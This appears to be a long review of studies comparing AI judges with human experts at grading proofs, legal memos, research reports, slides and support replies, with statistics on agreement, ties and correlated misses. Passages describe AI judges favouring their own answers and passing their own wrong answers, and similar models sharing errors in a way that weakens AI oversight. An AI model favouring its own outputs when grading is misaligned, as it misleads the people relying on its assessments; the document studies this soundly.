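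The experts' known mistakes were of a different kind. They overlooked single steps in long proofs or did not know a result from outside their own specialty. A second marker often corrected these mistakes, which is how the researchers learned of them. Repeated attempts by a model help less than a second marker does, as in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests. A majority vote over five attempts raised GPT-5's agreement with the Open Proof Corpus labels by only 1.5 points.

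When a professional marks a minor translation error, such as an awkward phrase, and a model does not, the model may have missed a fault or may have a higher threshold for what counts as one. When only the model marks a phrase, the same may be true of the professional. The evidence does not show which explanation is right. Almaghout and colleagues did not have another expert judge the disputed passages without knowing who had marked them, so their figures show how far the models depart from professional practice but not how often the professionals were right.

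## Choosing between two strong answers

When two answers are both sound, a judge has no error to point to, as there might be in a proof or a translation, and has to weigh their merits, usually without an answer key. The most direct test of how experts and AI judges handle this comes from Hwang and colleagues, who had five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, rank research reports. Two experts judged each comparison separately, and the six systems that wrote the reports differed widely in quality, so the researchers could measure agreement on both similar systems and very different ones.

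### Research reports of similar and different quality

The AI judge in this study, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each report separately on how many of the expected points it covered, how much of it was relevant and how well its citations supported its claims. The report with the higher average score won, and the researchers counted a tie when the averages were very close. They ranked the systems by the experts' preferences and then recalculated agreement for subsets of the systems.

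| Systems compared | Two experts agree | AI judge matches an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Best, third and worst | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Top three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Top two | 55.3% | 43.4% |

The judge agreed with an expert more often than a second expert did when comparing the best and worst systems, but less often when comparing the top two. As expected, experts agreed with each other more often on the best and worst systems than across all six, but they agreed no less often on the top two.

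The 600 comparisons cover 15 pairs of systems, so each pair has only about 40. The experts' 18-point drop between the two extremes could therefore be due to chance, but the judge's 40-point drop is too large for that. The method also slightly exaggerates the experts' drop, since two systems end up far apart in a ranking partly because the experts happened to agree about them.

Random error alone would not make the judge better than the experts on one pair of systems and worse on another, because a judge with less noise should be more accurate on both easy and hard pairs. If the reversal is real, the judge probably applies different criteria from the experts, which matters most when the reports are otherwise similar. The full rankings fit this explanation, since the experts put OpenAI's Deep Research third and the judge put it fifth. A stronger model did not solve the problem. When the researchers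 repeated the scoring with other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement with the experts over all six systems stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%.

Much of the experts' disagreement was about whether to call a tie. Under the researchers' strict rule, experts disagree when one calls a tie and another prefers one of the answers. Hwang and colleagues report that giving such cases half credit raises the experts' overall agreement to 82.9%, but that figure can't be right as described. The experts disagreed on 45% of comparisons, so half credit could add at most 22.5 points to their 55% agreement, for a total of 77.5%.

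If the researchers gave full credit when only one expert called a tie, the 82.9% figure would mean that the experts preferred opposite reports in only about 17% of comparisons. Only one expert would have called a tie in about 28%, so true half credit would put their agreement at about 69%. The strict rule also lowers the judge's figures. The judge's 43.4% on the top two systems does not mean that it usually picked the report the expert had rejected, and guessing evenly among the three verdicts would match an expert only a third of the time.

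Agreement rates therefore depend heavily on which systems a study includes. Adding one very weak system would raise the rate without making any judge better. Hwang and colleagues list other benchmarks of research reports. In those that give a percentage, experts agreed on 68% to 84% of comparisons, but each study compared only three or four systems.

One of the first large studies of AI judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), introduced MT-Bench and compared GPT-4's choices with people's, leaving out ties. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two chatbots were evenly matched, and nearly always when one was much stronger.

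### Work from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on a much wider range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their jobs and produced the slide decks, spreadsheets or documents each task required. Other experts in the same occupation then compared this work with a model's version, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For a public set of 220 tasks, OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same choices.

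Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and the grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. These figures give half credit when only one of the two calls a tie. Under this rule, a coin toss would score 50%. A judge that always called a tie would score at least 50%, and more if the experts called more ties.

If there were no ties and all errors were independent, the agreement formula would imply that experts who agree 70.8% of the time each pick the better piece of work about 82% of the time. The grader's 65.7% agreement would then imply an accuracy of about 74%. The gap is eight points in accuracy but only five in agreement because the experts' own errors reduce the difference in agreement. These estimates are only illustrative, since the experts did call ties. A modest number of ties would not change them much, because half credit treats a tie like a coin toss unless both sides call one.

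A bigger problem is that the formula assumes one piece of work is better. Experts' comments suggest that Claude Opus 4.1 was especially good at layout and formatting, and GPT-5 at following instructions and getting calculations right. If one expert cares more about an accurate spreadsheet and another about a presentable one, they can disagree without either making a mistake. The grader may then be closer to the experts' accuracy than 74% suggests, or its choices may just match some experts' preferences.

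As in the research reports, agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work experts could easily tell apart from a professional's. Experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model tested, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Comparisons at that level are close on average, though a single comparison may still have an obvious winner.

### Legal work written at known levels

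Neither study has a reference standard apart from the experts' own preferences. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to create one by varying the quality of work they requested. They had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for a client interview, with instructions that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on each task in six respects, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness.

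Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the results. For some tasks, a lawyer chose the better of each pair, with no ties allowed. For others, the lawyer scored each piece against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. The first two columns of the table give the share of individual comparisons that favoured the higher level. The last two give the share of pairs of neighbouring levels (excellent and good, or good and intermediate) that were ranked correctly when all the judgments on a task were combined.

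| | Single choices | Single rubric scores | Combined choices | Combined rubric scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% | 88% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% | 72% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% | – | – |

The lawyers' choices closely match the model of noisy comparison. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time and errors are independent, two lawyers should agree 55.7% of the time, and they agreed 55.3% of the time. Between 11 and 23 lawyers judged each pair of levels for each task, enough for their combined choices to be right much more often than a single one. However, the lawyers usually saw different versions of the work, so a misleading passage in one version would not have led them all to make the same mistake.

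Rubrics worked much less well. About three quarters of the scores on individual criteria were identical for the higher and lower levels. A criterion such as whether a memo mentions a filing deadline can't separate two memos that both mention it. GPT-5.4 also deducted more points for faults in excellent work, which cancelled much of what that work gained by meeting more criteria.

Claude Opus 4.8 (89.0%), Claude Sonnet 5 (85.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.0%) all easily beat the practising lawyers at these comparisons. But the higher-level work was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so a judge that ignored the law and always chose the longer document would have beaten every model. This makes the scores weaker evidence that the best AI judges are better than lawyers at this task.

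The researchers tested how much length mattered by having twelve of the lawyers judge 300 new pairs. Each pair included an excellent piece of work that the lawyer had already seen, but the researchers replaced the weaker piece with a new version, written at the same lower level but longer than the excellent one. The lawyers preferred the excellent work 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the first test. If length helped the excellent work in the first test as much as it hurt it in the second, the lawyers would prefer the excellent work about 57% of the time when both pieces were the same length.

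This is not necessarily a bias, because a longer memo may cover points that a shorter one leaves out. But it does mean that 66.9% overstates how well the lawyers could recognise good legal analysis apart from its length. The close match between predicted and actual agreement also does not prove that the errors were independent, because a shared preference for longer work would have counted as accuracy in nearly every pair. The second test used only lawyers, so it does not measure how much the AI judges relied on length.

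The lawyers also worked quickly, with a median of under two minutes per choice. GDPval's experts took over an hour, and Hwang's took about fifteen minutes. Two minutes is enough to notice that one memo is more thorough, but not to check its reading of a contract. Also, the answer counted as better is simply the one Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when told to do better work. Another Claude model may share its idea of excellent legal work, whether or not senior lawyers do. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the answer counted as better only 55.7% of the time, less often than any less experienced group. They may have been worse judges, or less impressed by the qualities that the instructions produced.

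### Checking criteria one at a time

Rubrics look much better when a study measures only whether judges agree on each criterion. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria that an answer either meets or does not. On 101 of the tasks, two experts and three AI judges marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. The AI judges' average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

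On this evidence, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini can stand in for a second expert for checking an answer against a list. The tiny lead over the experts means little, because the experts are slightly ahead on F1 score, another measure of agreement (0.813 against 0.802 for GPT-4.1). The experts agreed only modestly with each other, though the criteria were supposed to be objective.

The result does not apply to choosing between strong answers. Two good answers will meet most of the same criteria, as they did in the legal study, so the choice depends on the few criteria that differ or on qualities that are not on the list. A judge could agree with experts on every criterion and still have no basis for preferring one answer. A high kappa on criteria therefore does not show that the scores can be used to rank two similar systems.

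### When the judge's own scores are close

Users of an AI judge don't usually know how close two answers are in quality, but they can see how close the judge's scores are. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether close scores are a useful warning that the judge's choice may be wrong. Coding agents had to rebuild 1,000 diagrams from research papers as editable PowerPoint slides. GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100, and human annotators, whom the paper does not describe as subject experts, compared slides in pairs. The table covers the 2,990 comparisons in which the annotator chose a winner.

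| Gap between the judge's two scores | Agreement, one scoring run | Agreement, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to under 5 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to under 10 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

When two scores were less than two points apart, the judge's choice was no better than chance. This is unsurprising because its score for the same slide varied by three or four points from run to run, so the difference between two scores would typically vary by four or five points by chance alone. Averaging three runs removes some of this variation, and overall agreement with the annotators rose from 72.4% to 75.1%, but agreement on the closest pairs stayed near 50%. Fan and colleagues sensibly treat gaps below two points as ties.

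They also report that the judge agrees with people more often (72.4%) than people agree with one another (59.1%), but this comparison may not be fair. The judge's figure excludes the roughly 30% of comparisons that an annotator called a tie, and the paper doesn't state whether the human figure does too. When the researchers kept the ties and let the judge call ties as well, it agreed with the annotators only 51% to 53% of the time (kappa 0.25 to 0.28). If the human figure includes ties, the annotators agreed with one another more than the judge agreed with them. The human figure also comes from only 154 pairs.

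### Good style and wrong proofs

In the comparisons so far, both answers have been at least roughly sound. A judge who compares answers on style or clarity may not notice when one of them is wrong. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, show how much this can distort a comparison. They had 13 leading models solve 382 competition problems and ranked the models on aspects of proof quality, such as whether a proof is concise, avoids heavy calculation and is easy to follow. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, judged the last two. The main rankings include only pairs in which both proofs passed a correctness check.

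When the researchers removed that condition, the ratings of the most accurate models fell and those of most other models rose. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating for avoiding heavy calculation fell by 376 points, while that of the much less accurate Step-3.5-Flash rose by 326 points, putting it in first place. Step-3.5-Flash's wrong proofs tended to be very high-level, which made them look simple. A wrong proof can easily be shorter and clearer than a right one, because it can leave out the hard part. So even when a judge follows its instructions, as this one did, its preference between two polished answers is of little use until someone has checked that both are correct.

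When two proofs are both correct, often neither is better for every reader. An expert may want the shortest argument, while a student needs the steps that the expert would cut. Petrov and colleagues therefore treat most of their measures as descriptions of a model's style rather than as quality scores.

Their results also show that rankings change easily when models are close. They told the models to write in a particular way, for example with lighter or heavier calculation, and checked which pairs of models changed places. Three quarters of the reversals involved models within 200 rating points of each other, although fewer than half of all pairs were that close. The order changed most when the models had to write harder proofs. Ratings for ease of following covered such a narrow range that the judge would prefer the top model to the bottom one only about 65% of the time.

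### Judges that prefer their own work

In a close comparison, even a slight preference for a familiar style can decide the result. GDPval's automatic grader, which is based on GPT-5, matched the experts less well on work by OpenAI's stronger models than on work by other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. The closeness of the comparisons is a less likely explanation, because the model that came closest to the professionals was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

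A preference of this kind does not always change a ranking. In the PowerPoint study, GPT-5.4 gave the top four places to versions of GPT-5.5, but so did the human annotators and Qwen3.6-27B, a judge from another model family. Based on the annotators' ratings, the lowest of the four would win about 83% of comparisons with the next system. A small bias towards GPT models could not have overturned a lead that large, though it could easily decide the order of two systems that people find hard to separate.

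### Rankings built from unreliable choices

Developers mostly use AI judges to rank systems rather than to settle single comparisons. A judge that often errs on single pairs can still produce a good ranking. Suppose a judge prefers the better system's answer 60% of the time, with independent errors. Over 100 questions, it will put the two systems in the right order about 98% of the time. In the PowerPoint study, GPT-5.4 agreed with only 72% of the annotators' individual choices, but its average scores for the ten systems correlated at 0.96 with the ratings that Fan and colleagues calculated from those choices.

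The research reports give weaker support. Hwang and colleagues compared the judge's ranking with the experts' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders, and got only 0.40. The two final rankings disagree on four of the 15 pairs of systems. Three of these pairs involve Elicit, a research assistant that the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, tau rises to 0.70. The researchers had put all the reports into one format, which they suspect made Elicit's harder to read. If so, the experts were partly judging the reformatting. More questions would not have fixed this, because averaging over questions does not remove a consistent difference between what the judge rewards and what people want.

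Averaging can even make such a difference more visible. In the legal study, GPT-5.4's rubric scores were higher for excellent work than for good work on only 7 of the 30 tasks after the researchers combined all the scores for each task. With so few tasks, that could be partly chance, but the deductions for faults pushed the scores in the wrong direction, and combining more scores would not have helped.

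Consistent differences between AI judges and human experts matter most when two answers are ranked next to each other. The agents in the PowerPoint study worked in two ways, one of which produced better-looking slides but lost the connectors that keep arrows attached to boxes. GPT-5.4's scoring rules penalised this loss heavily, while the annotators seem to have cared more about appearance. The judge and the annotators therefore preferred different versions in two of the five pairs where the same model worked both ways. The annotators rated the two versions in one of these pairs almost equally. Fan and colleagues accept that their high overall correlation is only weak evidence about close pairs.

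Long leaderboards contain many close pairs. If four systems are evenly spaced between the best and the worst, adding six more in the same range cuts the gap between neighbours to a third. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so each pair of neighbours needs about nine times as many questions. If the judge prefers the better of two neighbours only 55% of the time, 100 questions will put them in the right order about 84% of the time. A ranking of ten systems has nine such pairs, so at least one will probably be in the wrong order, even if the correlation for the whole list is very high.

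## How much the judge knows about the subject

The studies so far mostly treat subject experts as one group. A study that recruits computer scientists counts someone who builds databases as an expert, even though that person may know little about machine translation. Hwang and colleagues, whose AI judge did worst on the closest pairs of research reports, also varied how well their experts knew the questions.

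### Near-experts and deep experts

In one test, four computer scientists sorted existing questions by how close they were to their own field, and each judged reports on five of the closest. In the other, all five annotators wrote five new questions each, ideally from their own research, and judged the answers. Hwang's group calls the first set near-expert judgments and the second deep-expert judgments. Almost the same people took part in both tests, so the comparison is between degrees of familiarity with the question.

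The experts ranked the reports and also scored them on the AI judge's own criteria. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge and the expert agreed.

| | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ranking | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance to the question | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations fit the claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether claims are fully supported | 63.3% | 53.3% |

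These figures come from only 60 near-expert and 75 deep-expert comparisons. The drop in the first row is smaller than the standard error (about eight points), so it could easily be chance. Agreement also doesn't decline steadily with expertise. When the same experts judged randomly assigned questions in the main study, the judge matched them only 51.6% of the time. They didn't score the separate criteria in that study, and doing so later may have brought their rankings closer to the judge's.

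Hwang and colleagues expected more expertise to mean less noise and so more agreement. The agreement formula supports this if errors are independent. A judge that is right 70% of the time agrees with an expert who is right 70% of the time on 58% of pairs, and with an expert who is right 90% of the time on 66%. If agreement really drops as expertise rises, the judge may be less accurate on specialised questions, the near-experts may share some of its mistakes, or the deep experts may want things that nobody else would look for. Having two deep experts judge the same question would help to tell these explanations apart, but each one judged only their own questions.

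The rise in agreement on relevance may have little to do with subject knowledge, since someone who wrote a question knows what they meant to ask. The researchers suggest that people who know the literature well expect more from a citation meant to support a claim. In a follow-up with 15 other researchers and 80 claims, the judge was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements over support.

The researchers also returned to 151 disagreements about relevance and showed the experts the judge's reasons where it had given any. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's verdict, while deep experts were more likely to call the matter subjective. Near-experts may have switched because the reasons taught them something or because they were less confident in their own view. Nobody established which verdicts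 were right, so the result doesn't show who should have deferred to the judge.

### Lay raters, experts and models

An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap between experts and people with no training in the field. It had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 requests in their field. When told to act as an expert, GPT-4, the AI judge, agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Without that instruction, both figures were four percentage points lower. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

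The experts' comments show what GPT-4 overlooked. One dietitian objected that an answer did not warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often did not flag harmful advice of this kind. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client.

Ten lay users per field then made the same choices, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time without an instruction to act as an expert. Random error cannot easily explain this. If the dietitians preferred the better answer, GPT-4 was right 64% of the time, and even a lay user who always chose the better answer would have agreed with GPT-4 on only 64% of the requests. GPT-4 and the lay users probably shared preferences that the dietitians did not. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models largely on lay people's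 ratings. However, these differences may rest on only a few requests. All of GPT-4's overall agreement rates are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each request counted once. In that case, the expert instruction changed the result on one request per field, and the gap between lay users and dietitians was four requests.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, which tested 11 models on 20 collections of human judgments. Where people had given graded scores, every model's scores correlated better with non-experts' scores than with experts'. This may be partly because experts and non-experts tend to rate different kinds of material.

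Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (May 2026) found in *When Support Escalates Distress* that the gap can depend on the quality being judged. GPT-5.3 wrote replies to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It then rated the replies on regulation (how far they calmed the poster) and escalation (how far they intensified the poster's distress, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame). Two researchers with expertise in psychology rated 20 of the replies, and 68 lay people rated a separate selection. For replies written without a persona, the table gives each group's agreement with GPT-5.3 as a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

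| | Experts and GPT-5.3 | Lay raters and GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Escalation | 0.81 | 0.22 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that lay people can recognise a comforting reply but cannot reliably recognise one that makes matters worse. Some of the gap may be noise, because each lay rater saw only three replies, too few to settle on a standard easily, while each expert rated all 20. But the same lay raters did as well as the experts on regulation, so inexperience with the scale probably does not explain the whole gap. The high figure for experts comes from two people rating 20 replies. It also shows only that GPT-5.3 and the experts apply the concept of escalation in the same way, and GPT-5.3 was rating its own replies.

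### Questions the judge cannot answer

AI judges have gaps in their knowledge too. In a question from *No Free Labels*, a business leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to show the effect on its 2023 accounts. Accounting rules allow the business to spread the cost of leasing low-value items evenly over the lease, so nine months of the $21,000 total comes to $7,875. A judge that does not know this rule could easily accept an answer that reports the $3,000 paid in 2023.

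Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 such questions with full answers, at about an hour per question. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and each of the 1,200 answers received three expert verdicts. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. They did this with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with an expert's. The table gives kappa with the experts for a large and a small model.

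| | No reference | Judge's own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions it got right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it got right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges were much worse on questions they could not answer themselves. Those questions were presumably harder, but difficulty alone cannot explain the gap, since giving the judges an expert's answer closed most of it. Self-preference probably explains part of the gap. When a pair includes the judge's own answer, that answer is correct if the judge got the question right and incorrect if it got the question wrong. A judge that simply favoured its own answers would therefore judge these pairs more accurately on questions it could answer. Krumdick and colleagues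 did find that the models passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers.

The experts had the reference answers when they marked, so the study does not show that they would have done better than the AI judges without that help. The fair comparison is with the last column, where the judges also had the reference answers.

A reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa with the experts was 0.69 with expert-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which experts had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. An expert can therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing a new one, but the check is necessary. Of the 40 GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied as references for its mathematics and reasoning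 questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

The judges in this study date from 2024. Newer models can answer more of these questions, so they should need a reference less often, but they may show the same weakness on harder questions.

### Evidence the judge is not shown

Even a judge who knows the subject well cannot detect some errors from the reply alone. One user asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say, though one gave a price range per square foot. An experienced builder who saw only the reply might know the usual cost, but could not know what the passages said. An AI judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but caught the error once it also had the passages.

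*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how AI judges perform without the material that an answer had to respect. Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims passed, was 57% to 59% without the documents and 78% to 80% with them. Guessing gives 50%. Without the documents, Claude Opus 4.8 performed almost the same as the cheapest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much.

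Kumar and colleagues also found that a reference answer can make a judge less accurate. When Gemini checked news summaries against the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When it also had a good human-written summary, it wrongly flagged 70%. Two good summaries can include different facts, and the judge apparently treated anything missing from the reference as an error. On factual questions with one right answer, a reference helped, as it did in *No Free Labels*.

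Poor reports do more damage when a system acts on them automatically. The researchers had small open models revise their answers after feedback from Gemini, and checked the revisions with programs or answer keys. The table shows the share of requirements met, or of answers correct, after one round.

| | Following instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
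| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact report of what failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction-following tasks, the uninformed judge's reports led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that they had already met. Without a report, the models fixed 98 and broke 56. Over three rounds on a smaller set, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68%.

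This case is extreme because the judge could not see any of the instructions. In a more realistic version, it saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, which a company might keep in a separate set of instructions. Its reports still lowered the share by eight points. On factual questions, its feedback did about as much harm as telling the model to revise without giving a reason. On arithmetic, telling the model to revise without a reason did the most harm, because the model then changed many correct solutions. A stronger model might have ignored more of the false complaints. The harm recurred with a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which also improved all three results when it had the material.

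### Whether deeper experts judge better

Knowledge of the subject helps a judge when the error is a matter of fact, such as an accounting rule. Mathematicians, for example, have wrongly failed proofs that relied on theorems they did not know. But depth of knowledge is not all that matters, since even highly trained specialists disagree with one another on some criteria.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 AI replies on eight qualities. Their intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. This measure is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where an error could do the most damage, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

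In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent clinical approach as the reason for their ratings. They differed, for example, on how directive a model should be with someone at risk. The study concludes that the disagreement is not measurement error. The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists had different standards, but a standard can be coherent and still be bad for patients. People can also give sensible reasons for a score they would not give again a week later.

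Experts can also agree much more on one quality of a reply than on another. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median agreement among three experts was 0.53 for empathy and 0.28 for fluency. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning step by step, agreed with the experts at 0.55 for empathy and 0.48 for fluency. It may have judged fluency more consistently than they did, or picked up a preference they partly shared.

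When one specialist disagrees with all the others, only a standard outside the experts' opinions can show whether that specialist saw something the others missed or just has an unusual preference. Finance questions with one right answer have such a standard. For research reports, someone could check disputed claims against the cited papers, but this would not settle which points a report should cover. For emotional support, the most relevant standard is whether people feel or cope better after reading a reply, which Chi and colleagues did not measure.

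## Whether experts and models miss the same errors

An organisation that can afford both an expert and an AI judge can have both check every answer and investigate whenever either one reports an error. The pair then overlooks only the errors that both miss, but their separate miss rates don't determine how many those are. If an expert misses 40% of errors and a model misses 30%, the pair could miss anything from none, if they never miss the same error, to 30%, if the expert misses every error the model misses.

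### The joint miss rate

The share of errors that both readers miss is

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ is the share of errors that the expert misses, m₂ is the share that the model misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. If their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. If the expert and the model tend to miss the same errors, ρ is positive and the second term adds to the total. The table uses the miss rates of 40% and 30%.

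| ρ | Both miss | Model's miss rate on errors the expert missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 58% |
| 0.8 (the maximum here) | 30% | 75% |

Of 1,000 real errors, a pair with independent misses lets 120 through, and a pair with a ρ of 0.5 about 232. A more accurate model can therefore be a worse partner. A model that misses only 20% of errors but has a ρ of 0.5 with the expert gives a joint miss rate of 18%, compared with 12% for the weaker model with independent misses.

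Acting on every complaint from either the expert or the model also combines their false alarms. If the expert wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, the model wrongly flags 20%, and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag 24%.

### Shared difficulty and shared error

An expert and a model can miss the same errors even when they reason quite differently, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard. The expert misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and the model misses 5% and 55%. Their overall miss rates are still 40% and 30%. Even if their misses are unrelated within each half, they both miss the same 19.5% of errors, instead of the 12% expected if their misses were unrelated overall. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.33.

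Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment that ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A 1985 theoretical paper had shown that this would happen if some inputs were harder than others.

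Shared difficulty means that both readers are uncertain and may make different mistakes, while shared error means that both are confidently wrong for the same reason. An organisation can often spot uncertainty from signs such as a hesitant comment or a verdict that changes on a second reading, and send those cases to a third reader. It can't spot shared errors this way, because both readers are confident and agree with each other.

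Judges that rely on the same false information can make the same error. In an experiment for *JABER*, a method of checking labels, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) gave language models background notes containing false statements. One claim denied that *The Hobbit* came out on 21 September 1937. The book did come out that day, so the correct label was "refuted", but the notes gave the date as 22 September. One model accepted the false date when it checked the label, and a second replaced the correct label with the wrong one. A third model, which had not seen the notes and looked up its own evidence, restored the correct label. Another model that had read the notes would probably have repeated the mistake.

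*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) describes the same mechanism mathematically. A person and a model each add up the evidence from a set of cues. For a given true answer, the covariance between their totals grows in proportion to the number of cues they share. If all cues are equally informative and the person and the model each use ten, with five in common, the correlation between their totals is 0.5. The correlation between their misses would be somewhat lower, because a yes-or-no verdict leaves out how strong the evidence was.

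Experts and AI judges may well both be swayed by how polished an answer is. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure and accepted well-formed wrong answers. The AI graders of olympiad proofs similarly gave high marks to polished proofs with false central claims. This is a reason to expect shared errors, but Oliveira's evaluators were all human, so the study did not measure whether experts and AI judges miss the same ones.

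### Overlap among models

Multiple-choice tests can show whether models share errors, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often than others did. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

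Random choice is a weak baseline, because well-written wrong options attract people too. Kim's group did not test people on the same questions, so some of the overlap beyond chance may come from tempting options rather than from anything peculiar to language models. The overlap still matters when one model marks another. When the researchers used a model's answers in place of the answer key, that model overrated weaker ones because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

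In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

To compare overlap between weak and strong models, researchers have to correct for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, whatever their mistakes look like. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, handle this with a measure built like kappa. They estimate how often two independent models of the same accuracy would choose the same option if they spread their mistakes evenly:

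expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies and k is the number of options. Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions should agree on 49% + 3% = 52% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so it also distinguishes a confident mistake from a near-tie.

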